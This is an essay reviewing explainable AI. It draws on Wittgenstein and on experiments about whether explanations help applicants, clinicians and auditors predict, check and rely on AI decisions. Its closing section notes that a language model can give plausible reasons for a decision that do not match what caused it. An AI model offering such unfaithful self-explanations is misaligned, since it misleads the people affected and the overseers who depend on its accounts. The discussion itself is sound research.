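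The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent because that makes it easier to predict. Someone playing against a chess computer does better to assume it wants to win and knows the rules than to calculate the flow of electrons inside it. Zerilli applies this to a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. One might describe it as believing that people over a certain age with serious offenses are high-risk, without claiming it literally has beliefs. Such descriptions can be short. One American risk tool used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

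People can check an explanation by testing predictions based on it. If a lender says it refused an applicant because she had two commitments, people should be able to predict from this what it will do with the next applicant who has two. Zerilli asks that explanations of AI decisions be at least as accurate, in this sense, as the ones people give for their own decisions. This standard is hard to apply because, as Zerilli admits, it may be impossible to measure how accurate people's explanations are.

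Prediction alone is not enough, because a person could run a simulation of a system and foresee every output without learning why it produces any of them. A good explanation also does not make a decision good. Someone who knows why a chess computer moved its knight still needs to know chess to judge the move.

A bigger difficulty is that a false account can also predict well. In one of Zerilli's examples, a model uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. An explanation that gave race as the reason for a high score would be somewhat misleading, but Zerilli would still value it if it predicted the scores accurately. An auditor looking for unequal results might agree, but someone who wants to change her own result has more reason to object. Suppose a lender's model relies on postal codes, and an explanation attributes its refusals to ethnicity. The explanation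 might predict most refusals, but an applicant couldn't learn from it that moving house would change her score. In Speith and colleagues' terms, she could predict the model's decisions but not intervene.

### One new test result

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, call a system explainable insofar as people can use what it offers to coordinate, check and repair what is going on. They imagine a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It uses a simple score:

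score = 1 (abnormal ECG) + 1 (elevated troponin) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1 (clear cause outside the heart)

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Each term counts toward the score only if it applies to the patient, and the clinic fast-tracks patients who score at least 2.

Priya, a nurse, enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG, whose troponin result is still pending. The score is 1.5, so the patient has to wait. When the result comes back elevated, Priya changes that one entry and the score rises to 2.5. Dana, the physician, asks why the patient is now on the fast track, and Priya answers that the ECG is abnormal and the troponin elevated. Dana can check this in her head, because those two findings add up to 2 even without the patient's age. She can also work out that a normal troponin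 result would have left the score at 1.5.

The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the fast track and gives plausible reasons. Dana asks what it would recommend if only the troponin changed from elevated to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would probably still recommend the fast track. When Priya enters the new troponin result, the recommendation and the reasons change, and the staff have no fixed set of factors to check the change against. The chatbot's advice may be good, but the staff can't tell in advance how one new test result will affect it.

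Pafla and colleagues think a larger system could meet their standard if it let people inspect and edit the information it relied on, so they don't reject language models outright. A score needn't be additive to meet the standard either. In the example of the refused applicant, anyone who has the lender's four-row table can look up the effect of canceling a card. The clinic example is invented, so it can't establish how often chatbots behave like this. Real staff could learn something about the chatbot's behavior by entering the same patient several times with one detail changed, though this would be slower than using the score.

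### Which of the four cases can the applicant predict?

Before any explanation, the refused applicant knows only one of her lender's four decisions, the one on her own application. We can compare kinds of explanation by how many of the four she can be sure of after each.

| What the lender tells her | Decisions she can be sure of | Her likely guess about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| It refused her because of her existing credit commitments | Only her own | It approves people with neither (wrong) |
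| Her score was 0.60, the average is 0.55, and her SHAP values are 0 for the card and +0.05 for the loan | Only her own | It refuses everybody else too (wrong about two of the three) |
| It would have approved her without the card | Two | It approves people with neither (wrong) |
| It would have approved her without the card, or without the loan | Three | It approves people with neither (wrong) |
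| She should give up one commitment but not both, because it refuses people with neither | All four | |
| It approves people with exactly one commitment, because one shows that another company trusts them and two suggest strain | All four | |

She would make the guess in the second row if she treated the SHAP values as fixed amounts. She would then expect a score of 0.60 for someone with only a loan and 0.55 for the other two types, all below the threshold of 0.65.

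Other things matter besides the number of correct predictions. If she wants one loan soon and nothing else in her life is about to change, the single counterfactual may be enough. The last two explanations let her predict equally well, but only the last gives her a reason she can dispute. A real model would have too many cases for her to go through, so a fair test would focus on the situations she is likely to be in when she next applies.

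### What "appropriately" adds

A person can go on with a system easily and still make mistakes. While the troponin result was pending, Priya entered 0, the same value she would enter for a normal result. She could predict the score exactly. But a patient with a damaged heart might wait longer because the laboratory was slow, and nobody could discover this problem by getting better at predicting the score.

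Zerilli describes a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Doctors who had learned this pattern could anticipate the system's outputs. But they could seriously harm patients with asthma by giving them less care, because these patients probably recover well thanks to more aggressive treatment. Doctors need medical knowledge as well as knowledge of the system to see the mistake.

So an explanation has to enable a person to go on using the system, or dealing with it, *appropriately*, and not just to go on. Article 13 of the AI Act uses the same word without defining it. The standard for what counts as appropriate has to come from outside the system, and people disagree about the source.

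The provider's instructions are the easiest standard to apply, but a provider may write them mainly to protect itself. If the standard is the bank's goals, a loan officer uses a score well when the bank makes more money, but applicants may not accept that standard. Zerilli relies on the norms of the field, such as those of prudent lending, but these mainly protect the lender. One could also judge by results and ask whether officers show appropriate reliance. In lending, however, nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. The law forbids some uses of a score and leaves many others open.

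Wittgenstein's appeal to a shared practice doesn't settle the matter. The practice of adding makes 1,002 the right number to write after 1,000 when someone is adding twos, but it gives nobody a reason to add twos. Suppose all of a bank's loan officers treat a foreign surname as a reason for extra caution. A new officer who does the same is going on as his colleagues do, and they might correct him if he didn't, but the applicants with foreign surnames had no say in the practice.

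Speith and colleagues do not specify the standard. In their example, an auditor checks the hiring system against whichever notion of fairness someone has chosen. This keeps the account flexible, but it allows a lender to choose a standard that its explanations already meet. Anyone who claims that an explanation enables appropriate use should therefore name the standard and say who set it. When the lender's and the applicant's interests conflict, a standard set by the lender alone is not a good test of what the applicant needs.

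### Learning by practice

A loan officer who has seen thousands of scores may predict the next one well even if nobody has explained the model to him. April's consultant is in a similar position. Speith and colleagues accept that people can learn to predict a system just by observing its inputs and outputs. If people can learn this through practice, why would they need an explanation?

The objection has some force where people can practice. An explanation should then teach them something they wouldn't have learned by spending the same time on examples. But an applicant may see only one decision, so she can't practice. And the officer finds out which approved applicants default but not which refused ones would have repaid, so he may become good at predicting the score without learning when to overrule it.

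Habits can also outlast the conditions that made them useful. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Skills are specific to a task, people can learn them, and people have some control over when to use them. An officer who reacts to a score of 0.60 out of habit may keep doing so after the bank has replaced the model. A short explanation of what has changed could help him regain some of that control.

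### People who never touch the system

Talk of "using" a system fits the loan officer better than the applicant, who never operates the model. But the applicant still has to respond to its decision by reapplying, challenging it, trying another lender or giving up.

Pafla and colleagues describe a waiting room in which patients hold numbered tickets. The screen calls 7, then 9, then 31, 27 and 44. People begin to argue, and some plead their case at the desk. An AI assistant displays the message "Triage override applied" with a list of factors such as "higher risk", which doesn't calm anyone. Then Mae, the senior clerk, tells the room that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will also be for emergencies, and that ticket 10 will follow. People sit down again after she points to a banner that will show when an override is happening and asks anyone whose symptoms get worse to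 come to the desk.

None of the patients uses the assistant, and Mae tells them nothing about how it works. They can go on because they know what will happen next and what they can do about it. This answers the objection well, but it also reveals a danger, because they would have sat down just the same if Mae had invented the accident. An explanation has to be true as well as effective, and the patients' calm is not evidence that it is true.

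The example also suggests that an account limited to understanding the AI system is too narrow. The woman with someone else's loan on her record needs to check that record, and predicting the model's output would not help her do so. Decision subjects need to be able to deal with the whole decision, including the data, the threshold and the people who can change the result.

### The next case

The pupil who wrote 1,004 raises a more general problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) sets out the philosopher Saul Kripke's version of it. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic replies that nothing in her past use of "plus" shows that she meant addition. She might have meant a function that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If no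 finite set of examples can determine a rule, an applicant who has heard about a few cases seems to have no grounds for predicting the next one. Günther and colleagues' theorems are similar to this argument, since they show that any number of explanations can be uninformative about an unrestricted model.

Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein is controversial. Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and their grasp shows in what they do. People with the same training mostly go on in the same way, and they can correct those who don't. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) infers that a machine can produce the right arithmetical sequence without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

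An AI model is less puzzling than the pupil in one respect. Kripke's skeptic asks what a person *should* answer, given what she meant, but what a lender's model *will* output is a fact that anyone with access can find out by running it. The applicant is still worse off than the teacher, because the model didn't learn to assess borrowers by growing up among people who do. The way of continuing that seems natural to the applicant may therefore be a poor guide, as it is when she gives up both commitments.

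Something else therefore has to take the place of shared training. The lender can guarantee a limit on how irregular the model is, state which conclusions hold, as explanation cards do, or let the applicant try other cases and correct her expectations.

### Are black boxes a problem at all?

Readers of Wittgenstein disagree about how much the opacity of neural networks matters. Ground (2025), in *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts*, begins with a person asking why a system refused her a credit card. If the system is an old-fashioned program, the answer "because you met criteria A, B and C" can be true, and a person could in principle go through the same steps. For convolutional neural networks, a type often used to classify images, Ground holds that such an answer is false. We can describe the network's weights and how it learned them, but in some senses of "why" the question has no answer.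 Ground nevertheless thinks Wittgensteinians should be "intensely relaxed" about these systems.

The beetle in the title recalls a passage in which Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something called a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The contents of the boxes then make no difference to how people use the word. Someone persuaded by this might say that people can likewise learn to deal with a network without knowing what goes on inside it.

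In *Practice Makes Human*, Pelland, Trächtler and Love (2025) argue that after training, the function a deep-learning model carries out is "essentially unknowable to humans". A very large decision tree is different, because a person can inspect each step even if she can't take in the whole. A model that a company keeps secret is also different, because the company may know how it works. They stress that people now rely on unknown functions for high-stakes decisions, with practical and ethical consequences.

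Demichelis also sides with the pessimists, and compares a network to the linguist in a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points to a rabbit and says "gavagai", and the linguist can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, the classifier that had seen wolves only in snow attached the label "wolf" to the snow. Demichelis concludes that people's interpretations of such systems will never fully explain the underlying rules.

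Partial interpretations are less disappointing if, as Wittgenstein thought, an explanation only has to prevent misunderstandings that would actually occur. A doctor can learn to work with a network whose function nobody can state, provided she can notice and correct its errors, much as people get along without direct access to one another's thoughts. Pessimists have a stronger case when someone must predict how the network will treat people unlike any it has dealt with before. A common upbringing gives us some basis for predicting what another person will do, but we have nothing comparable with a network, so an auditor who must approve one for decisions about loans or treatment has good reason to be concerned.

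### The same ability can serve gaming

April can improve her rank by adding information she knows is influential. She might do this by learning a new skill, or just by working the right keyword into her application. The refused applicant could cancel a card she never uses, get the loan with a score of 0.8, and open a new card the following week. A lender might complain that such an explanation lets her do too much.

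One could reply that gaming a system isn't an appropriate way to go on with it. That reply works for the keyword if April lacks the skill it stands for. It works less clearly for the card, because the applicant deceives nobody and does exactly what the lender's rule rewards. If her finances are no better afterward, the problem is that the rule treats any card as a sign of financial strain, and the lender has more reason to improve the rule than to hide it.

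Secrecy is easier to defend in other cases, such as fraud detection, where a system would be of little use if everyone could predict what it overlooks. If the abilities are separated, an agency could keep claimants from predicting the system while still letting them check the facts about themselves and dispute an accusation. It could let an auditor predict the system as well.

### Going on well without a reason

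Suppose a lender openly refuses all women. An applicant can predict its decisions perfectly. She goes to a competitor, gets her loan the same day and has no further trouble. The first lender has still wronged her, and it seems she could demand that it justify itself.

Speith and colleagues can reply that predicting and intervening are only two of the abilities that matter. In the hiring case, they say that April can hold the company to account only if she can assess whether her rejection was appropriate. To do that, she may need the company's reasons for its criteria as well as a list of the features that affected the decision. The hiring manager may also need to be able to explain the decision to her. The same would apply to the woman at the openly sexist lender if she wants to hold the lender to account.

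Not everyone who wants an explanation will go on with the system. Suppose a hospital's system gives a patient low priority for an operation and he dies while waiting. His daughter will never deal with the system again and doesn't want to sue, but she wants to know why it happened. If making sense of her father's death counted as an ability, it seems almost any explanation would provide an ability of some kind, and we could no longer use the account to tell good explanations from bad ones. It seems better to admit that the hospital may owe her a reason even if she can do nothing with it. Whether it does depends on what people with power over others owe them, which we can't settle with a theory of understanding.

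## Do explanations help people use AI outputs well?

Experiments can test whether an explanation gives people the abilities that Speith and colleagues list, such as predicting what a system will do and judging when its output is wrong. Most participants in these experiments were clinicians or people recruited online, and most acted as operators. Few experiments have put participants in the position of a refused applicant.

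### Guessing what an algorithm will do

People can predict what some very complicated algorithms will do without any explanation. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms but was told nothing about how the algorithm worked. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

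The title names three properties that an algorithm needs to be predictable. It is available if the idea behind it comes easily to mind, compact if people can grasp it as a single idea, and aligned if they would apply the idea as the algorithm does. Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when their algorithm had all three properties and 54% of the time when it did not, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five algorithms with all three properties and at most 61.6% for each of the other 20.

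The algorithms' technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict how posts would be ranked by writing quality, even though that algorithm relied on ratings from a large language model. They did little better than chance when the algorithm simply ranked posts by the share of punctuation marks that were commas, because hardly anyone thinks to consider commas.

This theory implies that the rule the lender used to refuse the applicant is fairly predictable. "Approve people with exactly one credit commitment" is a single idea, and she would apply it just as the lender does. She is unlikely to think of it herself, but an explanation could supply it. However, Popowski and colleagues showed people ranked feeds, not explanations, and an applicant has only one decision to learn from. The theory is also partly true by definition, since people will find an algorithm easier to predict if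 it applies an idea as they would.

Some participants predicted well for the wrong reasons. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes alone, many thought it also used retweets, replies or views, which tend to rise along with likes. Overall, 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. A loan applicant with a similarly mistaken idea could predict a lender's decisions and still change the wrong thing before reapplying.

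In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked people whether a model's score would rise if a certain feature were higher, which is closer to what an applicant wants to know. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into four groups of 20. Everyone saw the features of a case and the model's output, and three groups also saw an explanation. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it. Another 80 people judged whether a model's training data contained a fault. In the faulty data, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38.

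| Explanation | Correct on whether a higher value would raise the score | Correct on whether the data had a fault |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 67.4% |
| Generalized additive model | 45.7% | 64.4% |
| None | 48.6% | 40.7% |

On the question about raising a feature, people with SHAP values did no better than chance. This result is expected from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which covers SHAP but not LIME. Many participants given LIME's scores learned to use them well, but others never did, and the 95% confidence interval for the group is 57% to 82%.

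SHAP did much better on the second task, where participants saw scatter plots of the explanations for 1,000 cases, far more than any applicant would get. Each group had 20 people, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the results show that a method that does well on one task may not do well on the other.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

A doctor who can predict what a system will recommend still has to judge whether the recommendation is right. Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when an AI model is reasoning badly. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and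 judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. In three of these, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example by making it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

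| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap highlights bones, which reveal a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice when a model did this and stop relying on it.

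A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. A clinician who sees highlighted ribs has to work out that the model is probably estimating age, and could instead assume that it has detected something too subtle for a person to see. The study is limited because clinicians answered an online survey and were not treating real patients. Heatmaps may also still help against bias, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, and a gain of 7 points would have undone most of the harm.

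Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the two parts of appropriate reliance separately. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT law school exam, along with an AI model's answers. Six of these answers were right and four were wrong, so a participant's accuracy was

0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery

Agreement is the share of the AI's correct answers that the participant accepted, and recovery is the share of its wrong answers that the participant replaced with the correct one. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 60%.

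| What participants saw | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its answer and its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Its answer and an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its answer and an explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group given the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. The other three groups would have done better by accepting every answer. That group still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected, but its agreement and recovery were both higher than any other group's, so the explanations didn't just make people defer to the AI more.

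The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. The 100 participants got 24.6% right on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with different kinds of AI support. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. People who saw a language model's explanations recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, but the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

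One possible reason is that readers can check a written argument against the wording of a logic question more easily than they can check a verbal description against a picture. But the experiments also used different language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so the newer model may have written better explanations. Each group had only 20 people.

Agreement with a wrong output is not always overreliance, because people sometimes make the same mistake on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* accounts for this by comparing consultations in which doctors saw the AI's suggestion with consultations in which the software produced one but didn't show it. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctors' diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40%)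 if they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Reporting only the 57% would have made the AI look much more misleading than it was.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors misjudged 29% of cases even though the AI gave them highly accurate recommendations. Their comments suggest they wanted an explanation when the system's estimate differed from their own. An explanation might have persuaded them, but the trial didn't compare explained recommendations with unexplained ones.

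### How much do explanations add on average?

Many favorable reports compare people who have an explained AI output with people who have no AI. This comparison can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the output. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) combines the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. It finds that people perform better with explained AI than without AI support, but little better than with the AI output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), also concluded that explanations were not the main source of the improvement.

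The type of explanation can matter for a particular task even though it made no difference on average. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, LIME and SHAP each did well on one task and badly on the other, and averaging the results would have hidden this.

Research on medical imaging shows a similar pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Accuracy was already close to 90% before the heatmap was added, which left less room for it to help.

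Language models' explanations have not clearly helped clinicians. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy improved by 25.8% when they saw only a prediction and by 17.7% when they also saw a language model's explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately with the explainable AI system, while senior clinicians changed little. This may be because the juniors had more to learn. But the system recommends a dose as well as explaining it, so the improvement may not have come from the explanations.

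The way He and colleagues produced the explanations is also a concern. They used an extension of SHAP that scores pairs of features as well as single ones, and a panel of doctors reviewed the results. The researchers then added constraints to the explanation method until its output agreed with medical common sense. Doctors will find such explanations easier to accept, but if the dosing model relied on something medically absurd, a method constrained to give sensible explanations could hide that flaw from the doctors who need to see it.

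Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) plausibly argue in *Explainable AI improves task performance* that explanations should help when people can use them to check a prediction against their own knowledge of the field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Explanations can therefore help people rely on AI appropriately, although they often don't.

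Some other factors seem to influence people's use of AI more dependably than explanations do. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compared four that researchers often study: clinicians' initial attitude to AI, their expertise, whether the AI gave an explanation, and whether it was right. The clinicians' initial attitude and the AI's correctness had the most consistent effects. A hospital choosing between a more accurate system and a better-explained one should probably give this finding serious weight, although it may still need explanations for other reasons, such as telling a patient why a doctor refused treatment.

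Perhaps people need time to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research has been too pessimistic about people and AI working together because it has paid too little attention to human learning. But feedback alone may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as very sensitive or hardly sensitive to a medicine. The physicians could have learned from the results of each treatment that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so.

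### Would a readable model do better?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read instead. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the recipient can't tell which cases those are. Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data has meaningful features, as credit and criminal records do. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

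This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate a model with a simpler one, as LIME does. A counterfactual can state exactly what a complex model would decide, but only for one other case, whereas a readable model lets a person work out the decision in any case.

Showing people how a model works does not clearly help them catch its errors. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were less able to correct it. The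 researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

These results don't refute Rudin, because the participants had to judge one apartment after another, while an auditor can spend weeks on a readable model and test it on unusual cases before anyone uses it. The results do suggest that a bank shouldn't expect its loan officers to catch a model's mistakes just because they can see its formula. A warning that an applicant is unlike those in the training data might help them more.

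An interpretable model helps people only if they see the part that makes it interpretable. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants saw feature importance scores from a generalized additive model and had to judge whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. They did no better than chance. They could have answered correctly by looking at the model's curve for that feature, but they saw only the importance scores, which show how much a feature contributes at its current value and not whether the curve rises or falls from there.

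A model's readability depends on its features as well as its type. Popowski and colleagues note that a linear model with convoluted features can be harder to understand than a neural network. The number of features matters too, since nobody could keep all 291 features of Nubank's earlier model in mind while deciding a case.

### Feeling helped

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is easier than testing what they can do with it, but *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows how misleading their answers can be. In the study, 189 people had to choose the best ages for fictitious Americans to start claiming Social Security, the public pension. Claiming later brings larger payments for fewer years, so the best age depends partly on how long the person will live.

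After each of ten practice cases, all participants were told the best answer. One group of 63 also received an "actionable" explanation, such as that a person should claim later because they will live long and get higher monthly payments. Another group received a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like an explanation but adds no information, such as that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group got no explanation. Everyone then worked through ten new cases without help, to test whether they could manage on their own.

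| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Actionable | 2.52 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| None | 2.87 years |

People with actionable explanations did significantly better than those with placebic ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. The advantage over no explanation is less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy but not for their average error. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves to reflect how a pension calculator works, so the experiment shows what a good explanation can achieve but not what a method such as SHAP would produce.

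People's ratings were somewhat informative, since those who did better in the test tended to say that the explanations had helped them more. But an applicant who rates a lender's letter highly usually hasn't tried to act on it yet, and she probably won't be asked again after she finds out whether it was useful.

People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The senior clinicians in He and colleagues' study also became more confident with the insulin system, although their accuracy barely changed.

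To judge explanations by something better than user satisfaction, researchers need to know what people want to do with them. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. The researchers used their answers to compile a catalog of 60 actions and the 12 kinds of information that people would use to take them. The actions include some within the system, such as opening a patient's record or asking for more information, and some outside it, such as calling a pharmacist or speaking to a student's parents.

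A developer can use the catalog to state in advance what people should do with an explanation, and then check whether they do it. If a list of drug interactions is supposed to make doctors call the pharmacist in doubtful cases, the developer can count the calls.

The catalog also includes changes in a person's mind. One doctor said that seeing which variables a model used would increase their trust in it, and the researchers counted this as an action. More trust isn't necessarily a success, because a placebic explanation might also produce it, and trust is useful only if the system deserves it. The interviews record what people said they would do when shown a picture of a screen, rather than what they do at work, and the researchers didn't ask patients or students what they would want to do.

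### What a null result can mean

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the problem may be the explanation itself or how people used it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to find out which. They treat an explanation as information for a particular decision and ask how much it could improve that decision. Answering this requires a list of possible actions, the facts that determine which is best, and a number for how good each action would be in each situation.

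One framework compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each kind of case turns out well. Suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants to a bank would repay a loan, and that the bank wants its loan officers to make as many correct decisions as possible. The ideal decision-maker would approve everybody if it knew only this figure, and would be right 60 times. With all the information in the files, it would be right 80 times. Suppose the officers are right 75 times when they see the model's score, and 77 times when they also see an explanation.

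| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | The most anyone could gain by using the information about each case | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Human-complementary value | The part of this gain that people's decisions don't already capture | 80 − 75 = 5 |
| Behavioral value | The improvement when people get the explanation | 77 − 75 = 2 |

The officers could gain at most five more correct decisions in 100, so an improvement of two is 40% of what was possible. In the full framework, the second row uses the best decisions that the ideal decision-maker could make if it saw only the officers' decisions. The example assumes that those decisions would also be right 75 times.

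Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. Software computes the explanation from the features and the model's output, so the explanation can't add any information about the case. Explanations help real people because people don't make full use of the information they already have. The theoretic value of an explanation therefore depends only on the task, and researchers can estimate it before they choose an explanation method or recruit participants.

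The proof has less force for a refused applicant, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who already knows how the features relate to the outcome. If the outcome is her lender's next decision, she doesn't know that relation, so even a perfectly rational applicant could learn something from an explanation.

Sometimes explanations can't help much because the task leaves little room for improvement. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, with help from an AI model. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. People can usually tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that they weren't already using in their decisions. A small pilot study without explanations would have shown this in advance.

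In other cases the explanation lacks the information needed for the task. Chen and colleagues trained a computer program on the same questions they gave participants. After 1,000 practice examples, it correctly predicted whether raising a feature would raise the score 64.9% of the time with SHAP values and 60.3% of the time without any explanation. A clearer chart or more patient participants would therefore hardly have made SHAP more useful on this task.

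LIME's results point to a different problem: many people failed to extract information that was available to them. The program reached 94.5% after only 16 practice examples, while people averaged 69.4% after 15. Better presentation or more training might have helped. The same may be true of Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps, which showed the biased models focusing on the wrong parts of the X-ray. But the confidence interval was so wide that the heatmaps might have had a useful effect that the study was too small to detect.

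A positive result can also mislead if the study doesn't compare the explanation with a random one. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME considered important raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may not have depended on which words LIME chose.

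The framework can only be used where the right answer is known. This is difficult in lending, because a bank would have to approve some applicants at random to learn whether those it normally refuses would repay. It would be easier to test whether explanations help people contest decisions. Researchers could give participants a fictitious refusal, put a false loan in some of their records, and count how many dispute the false loan after seeing SHAP values, a counterfactual or the record itself. None of the experiments described here did this, although a refused applicant may urgently need to be able to identify and dispute such an error.

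## Can a person rely on the reasons a language model gives for its own decision?

Suppose the refused applicant's lender replaces its four-row table with a language model. The model takes in her application, outputs "refused" and adds a paragraph about her existing debts, which she can read without knowing what a SHAP value is. If the paragraph leaves something out, she can ask about it, so the exchange is much closer to the conversation that Miller considers typical of human explanation.

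However, a SHAP value comes from a separate method with a fixed definition, and anyone with access to the model can recalculate it. The paragraph comes from the same system as the refusal, which can generate plausible reasons whether or not they match what led to the refusal. Many researchers rely on such text anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 22% of 1,000 recent papers involving step-by-step reasoning by language models treat the reasoning as an account of how the model works. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

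### Reasons before and after the answer

A model can generate reasons before or after its answer. Reasoning that comes before, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model generates it from all the text so far. A justification that someone requests after the decision can't have affected it.

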